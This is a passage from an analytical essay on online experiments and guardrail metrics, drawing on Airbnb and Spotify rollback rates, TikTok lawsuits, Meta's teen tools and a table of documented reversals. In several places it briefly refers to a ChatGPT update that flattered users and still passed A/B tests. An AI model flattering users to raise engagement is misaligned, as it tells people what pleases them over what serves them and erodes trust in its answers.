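The State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) alleges more broadly that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce time on the platform, including safety changes, and that product managers repeatedly overruled its American trust and safety staff. If so, the company had people who were willing to object but lacked the authority to decide. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Accused by State of Hawaii of Purposely Addicting Kids* reports that TikTok called the lawsuit "misleading and inaccurate" and said it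 had introduced more than 50 preset safety, privacy and security settings for teenagers.

### Tools that few people turn on

A safety tool can stay within a limit on lost time simply because few people use it:

average reduction = share of people who use the tool × reduction among those people

Suppose a tool cuts use by 20% among those who have it switched on. If 2% of teenagers turn it on themselves, average use falls by 0.4%, well within a 5% limit. If the company turns it on by default and 60% keep it, average use falls by 12%, which breaches the limit because the tool reaches more of the people it could help. A team that has to respect the limit therefore has a reason to leave the tool off by default.

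Massachusetts alleges that TikTok expected a setting for muting notifications to have "[n]o impact" on time spent or daily active users because few people would adopt it. The company allegedly expected the same of a tool that lets parents limit their children's screen time.

The public evidence about Meta's tools for teenagers concerns how many people used them, and does not show a similar limit on lost time. At an August 2026 trial in a case brought by four states, a prosecutor questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts people to stop after scrolling for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that very few teenagers used it when it first came out. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that it was "designed to fail" because users had to turn it on themselves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta's lawyer said the company's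 time-management tools showed how its approach had evolved.

The feature has been on by default for teenagers since Meta introduced separate teen accounts in 2024. That deals with the low uptake, but a reminder that reaches every teenager can still have little effect, as TikTok found with its 60-minute prompt.

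## How often short-term results mislead, and how often the checks stop a launch

The public learned about the flattering ChatGPT update because users complained, and about TikTok's limits on its screen-time tools because several states sued. Cases revealed by complaints and lawsuits don't show how common such failures are. Their frequency depends on three rates that are easy to confuse: how often a change's short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, how often a check stops a change, and how often the stopped change would have done harm.

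Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, and the effects of 20 reverse after the test ends, a reversal rate of 2%. Its guardrails stop 250 changes, a stop rate of 25%. If the company launched those 250 anyway and followed them for a year, it might find that 100 did lasting harm, so 40% of the stops were right. The 250 might not include any of the 20 reversals, because a two-week test can't measure harm that begins in the third month.

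### What industry experts believe about reversals

The fullest public account of reversals comes from the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe. Twenty-six experts from 15 platforms and four universities spent eight hours discussing and revising propositions that the organisers had drafted. The workshop's standard problem was to predict how a ranking change would affect daily active users after six months, using seven days of clicks, likes, return visits and similar measures.

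Most participants thought that effects often grow or shrink but usually keep their sign. They also thought that the public literature overstates how common sign reversals are, because reversals are more interesting to write about. The paper supports this view with evidence from two companies. At Netflix, launch decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time, and at Google, the short-run effect usually had the same direction as the long-run one.

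Participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more likely:

- changes to signals of content quality or relevance, such as the protections that Facebook removed in its minimal integrity holdout;
- "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away;
- price changes, where customers book at different times in advance, as at Airbnb.

Several experiments support the claim about content quality, and Airbnb has published work on pricing, but the paper cites no public experiment on games, so that claim is based on the participants' experience. The mechanism is plausible, though. If a game earns 10% more from each player but loses an extra 3% of its players every month, its revenue is 0.4% higher after three months than it would have been (1.10 × 0.97³), and 2.6% lower after four.

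Even if few effects reverse, some problems would also remain. An effect can keep its sign but shrink until the feature no longer covers its running costs. The participants disagreed about how often novelty effects change a decision. The paper deals with single changes, so it doesn't address small losses that add up over many launches. It also concerns the outcomes that platforms pursue. If flattery made people use ChatGPT more for years while leaving them worse off, the effect on use would never reverse.

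### Why long experiments can miss reversals

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Long tests require a lot of resources, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Expert judgement also influences which tests continue, and teams usually end obviously bad ones early.

A company that ends tests early when a change looks harmful will miss almost every such change that would have proved beneficial later. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests a year, 300 of the changes look harmful after two weeks, and 5% of those would prove beneficial within a year. That is 15 changes a year, or 45 in three years. If the company keeps only six of the 300 tests running each year, it can expect to find about one of the 45.

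Even so, most of the published reversals are of this kind, including Facebook's notifications and quality terms, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. This suggests experts may underestimate how often platforms reject good changes, though there are too few cases to tell by how much.

Larger collections of long experiments exist, such as the 196 from DoorDash that Hartog and colleagues used. In most of these experiments, the treatment effect varied much less over time than the control group's average did. This is expected if reversals are rare, but a small effect can change sign without varying much. A company with such a collection could count the changes that had a significant gain at 20 days and a significant loss at 55, but the count would leave out the tests it had ended early.

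### Microsoft's 2012 statement

Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in 2012 that they "could not find a single experiment" in which novelty or primacy effects turned a statistically significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other. Sigerson and colleagues quote this as evidence that reversals are rare, but they omit the closing words, "due to these effects", which limit the claim. The claim therefore doesn't cover people who gradually lose trust in a search engine, and the 2012 paper presents Bing's ranking bug as a case in which short-term and long-term objectives "diverge diametrically".

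Requiring two significant results also makes reversals hard to find. If a test has 80% power to detect the early gain and 80% power to detect the later loss, it will detect both at most 64% of the time. With 50% power for each, the figure is at most 25%. If Microsoft used cumulative averages, as in the paper's graphs of early trends, it would have needed even longer tests. A 1% gain for two weeks, followed by a 1% loss, leaves the cumulative average above zero until the end of the fourth week.

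Kohavi and colleagues also advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This saves time, but a company that follows the advice will rarely find out when a bad start would have turned into a good result. They report that significant effects, good or bad, more often grew over time than faded. This is good evidence that users' curiosity or confusion about a new feature seldom turned a clear gain into a clear loss, or the reverse, during Microsoft's tests, but weak evidence about what happens after six months.

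### How many changes Airbnb stops

According to InfoQ, Airbnb's guardrail system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about five of them after review.

Turning these counts into a rate requires the total number of experiments, which InfoQ does not give. Airbnb, in an undated post about scaling its experimentation platform, mentions about 500 experiments running at once. *4 Principles for Making Experimentation Count*, by a data scientist on Airbnb's Growth team, puts the number at about 700 in a given week. If the typical experiment lasts two to four weeks, about 500 to 1,500 finish each month, and Airbnb's guardrails stop between 0.3% and 1% of them. Both totals are probably older than the guardrail figures. If Airbnb was running more experiments when the guardrail figures were reported, the true share was lower.

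The share of Airbnb's tests that go badly may be higher than the 1% that the system stops. The system is meant to catch changes that help one team's metrics and hurt another's. A team whose change fails on its own target metric can abandon it without any review, and presumably many do.

### How many changes Spotify rolls back

Spotify's figures look very different. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions, meaning that something got worse. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* adds two more rates for the parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments:

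- The win rate is about 12%. A test counts as a win if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric shows a regression.
- The learning rate is about 64%. This includes wins, tests that detect a regression, and tests that find no effect despite having enough users to detect one.

If all these figures refer to the same experiments, 52% of tests produce learning without a win. That 52% would consist of the 42% with regressions and another 10% with an informative neutral result.

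The definition of the 42% shifts. Later in the same article, Rydberg says that these changes "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". That definition includes some changes that did no harm, so the share with a regression is lower than 42%. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* says instead that teams roll back about 42% of "launched experiments" to prevent regressions in secondary metrics, such as crash rates, session length and retention. It isn't clear whether "launched" means that teams had started the tests or had begun to release the changes.

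Spotify has a commercial interest in reporting a high rollback rate, because it sells its experimentation platform, Confidence, and a high rate makes the product look more necessary. Rydberg's article appears on the Confidence website with an offer of a free trial. That is no reason to think the figure is invented. Rydberg also doesn't clearly distinguish useless changes from harmful ones. In one example, five of a team's ten features improve the product, and the article counts the other five as having made it worse, although some might have had no effect.

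### Bugs, restarts and changes that simply fail

Many regressions have nothing to do with a misleading metric. As Spotify puts it, "To make things worse, all it takes is a bug." The company tests system updates and new infrastructure that aren't supposed to improve anything for users, mainly to check whether they make the app slower or less stable, for example by causing more crashes.

Spotify also counts restarts of the same experiment separately. If a team tests a new playlist screen, finds that it crashes, fixes the fault and gets a good result on a second test, Spotify records one experiment with a regression and one with a win. Half of these experiments count as failures, even though the company didn't reject the new screen.

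Other changes worsen the metric they were meant to improve, so an ordinary A/B test would stop them without guardrails. Rydberg says Spotify also often sees features gain attention at the expense of another part of the app, but gives no figures.

Airbnb's stop rate of less than 1% isn't comparable with Spotify's 42%, because Airbnb counts changes that its reviewers reject, while Spotify counts a much wider range of failures. The gap doesn't show that Spotify's guardrails work better or that its engineers have worse ideas.

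In about 36% of Spotify's experiments, the checks cannot give a reliable answer because the setup was faulty, the team ended the test early or there were too few users. Spotify counts these experiments as producing no learning. Its standard is strict, and a neutral test counts as one of these if even one relevant metric lacks statistical power. Across teams, the learning rate ranges from 16% to 76%.

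### How many stopped changes were harmful

No one knows how many of the 60 changes Airbnb stops each year would have harmed the company or its users, because Airbnb doesn't launch them. A significant loss in a two-week test may reflect real harm, but it may also be due to chance or fade within a month. The same uncertainty applies to Spotify's rollbacks. Spotify says that without experiments it would have shipped more "harmful or neutral" changes than helpful ones, but this groups the two together, so it doesn't show how many were harmful.

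A company could release a random sample of rejected changes to small groups and track the effects for a year. This would expose people to changes the company suspects are bad, which would be hard to justify if the possible harm were serious. It would also provide little evidence. If Airbnb tracked six of its 60 stopped changes and all six proved harmful, the true share of harmful changes among the 60 could still be as low as 61%.

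Airbnb flags and then approves about 240 changes a year. These would be easier to study, because the company could keep a small holdout for each. If many of the changes later proved harmful, that would show the reviewers are too lenient. But each holdout would have to be large enough to measure the effect, and detecting a retention loss of 0.1 points in the earlier example required 3.8 million users per group.

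Even if Airbnb learned that its checks were right every time they stopped a launch, it would not know how much harm they prevent. It would also need to know how many harmful changes passed every check, and it has not noticed those changes.

### What a low reversal rate adds up to

The number of launches that look good and later do harm is:

harmful launches = tests × share that win × share of winners that reverse

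Sigerson and colleagues put the lower end of the range for large platforms at 10,000 tests a year. A platform running that many tests with Spotify's win rate of 12% would have 1,200 winners. If it launched them all and 2% reversed, it would make 24 harmful launches a year. With 100,000 tests, it would make 240.

The 2% is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found no launch of this kind in Netflix's tests, but their sample was too small to rule out a rate of 2%.

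Whether 24 harmful launches matter depends on how much each one loses. If each loses as much as the average successful launch gains, together they cancel out 2% of the gains from the other 1,176. If each loses 20 times as much, they cancel out 41%.

The formula also leaves out good changes that the platform rejects. If another 3,000 tests a year end in a significant loss and 2% of those changes would have been beneficial, the platform rejects 60 good changes a year.

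When reversals are rare, most of the changes a check stops will be good ones, even if the check works well. Suppose a check for long-term harm catches half of the 24 reversals and wrongly stops 5% of the other winners. It prevents 12 harmful launches but also blocks 59 good ones, so only 17% of the launches it blocks would have been harmful. A company would have to decide whether avoiding 12 reversals is worth losing 59 improvements.

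The company can do better if it knows where reversals occur. Suppose all 24 reversals are among 60 launches that change content-quality signals. The reversal rate is still 2% overall, but it is 40% for those launches, so the company could run long experiments on 60 changes instead of 1,200. This makes the workshop's list of risky changes more useful than its general view that reversals are rare.

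The totals would also rise if companies tested more changes. Rydberg gives the example of a team that uses AI tools to go from 10 features a quarter to 40. If the whole platform did the same and the rates stayed constant, the 24 harmful launches would become 96.

### The documented cases

The table lists the main published cases in which a longer observation period or a different kind of evidence corrected an early result. Sigerson et al. and Cunningham et al. collect many of them. In some, only the early estimate of the effect's size was wrong.

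| Case | Early result | What corrected it | Before or after wide launch | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing: ranking bug | More queries and revenue | Analysis of why the metrics rose | Before | Not reported |
| MSN: new mail button | 28% more clicks | Suspicion of a large gain that was fading daily | Before | Not reported |
| WeChat: trending topics | More frequent use of search | Long-running experiment | Before | More than seven weeks |
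| Facebook: fewer notifications | Less use | Long-running experiment | Before | Within a year |
| Google: ads on phones | More ads appeared to earn more | Long-running experiments | After | About three months per study |
| Pandora: amount of advertising | Much smaller effects | Long-running experiment | After | A year |
| Pinterest: notification badges | 7% more daily users | Holdout | Probably after | More than a year |
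| YouTube: demotion of tabloid-style videos | Less watch time | Holdout | Probably after | Three months |
| Facebook: quality terms | Users with fewer of them were more active | Holdout | After | Between one month and two years |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update | Users in the A/B test liked it | Users' complaints, after OpenAI overruled its testers | After | Days |

Only four of the ten cases came to light before wide launch. Only two of these, the MSN button and WeChat's trending topics, were changes designed for users that looked good at first and were later dropped. The Bing case was a bug, and Facebook's notifications looked worse than they were.

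The table's cases are a skewed sample, so four in ten is not a reliable estimate of how often checks work in time. Guardrails have no row in the table, although Airbnb's alone stop about 60 changes a year. People have more reason to write a paper about a year-long experiment with a surprising result than about a routine stop. Several of the Facebook findings became public only through leaked documents, and other companies may have similar findings that haven't leaked. The table also can't include harm that no one noticed.

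Null results sometimes become public. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the public record of Facebook's long experiment without ads, reports no significant difference in the main comparison. Because this record already contains the result, outsiders cannot use it to tell how many similar experiments went unreported. If platforms registered every long experiment at the start, outsiders could count how many ended in a reversal, how many did not and how many the companies never reported.
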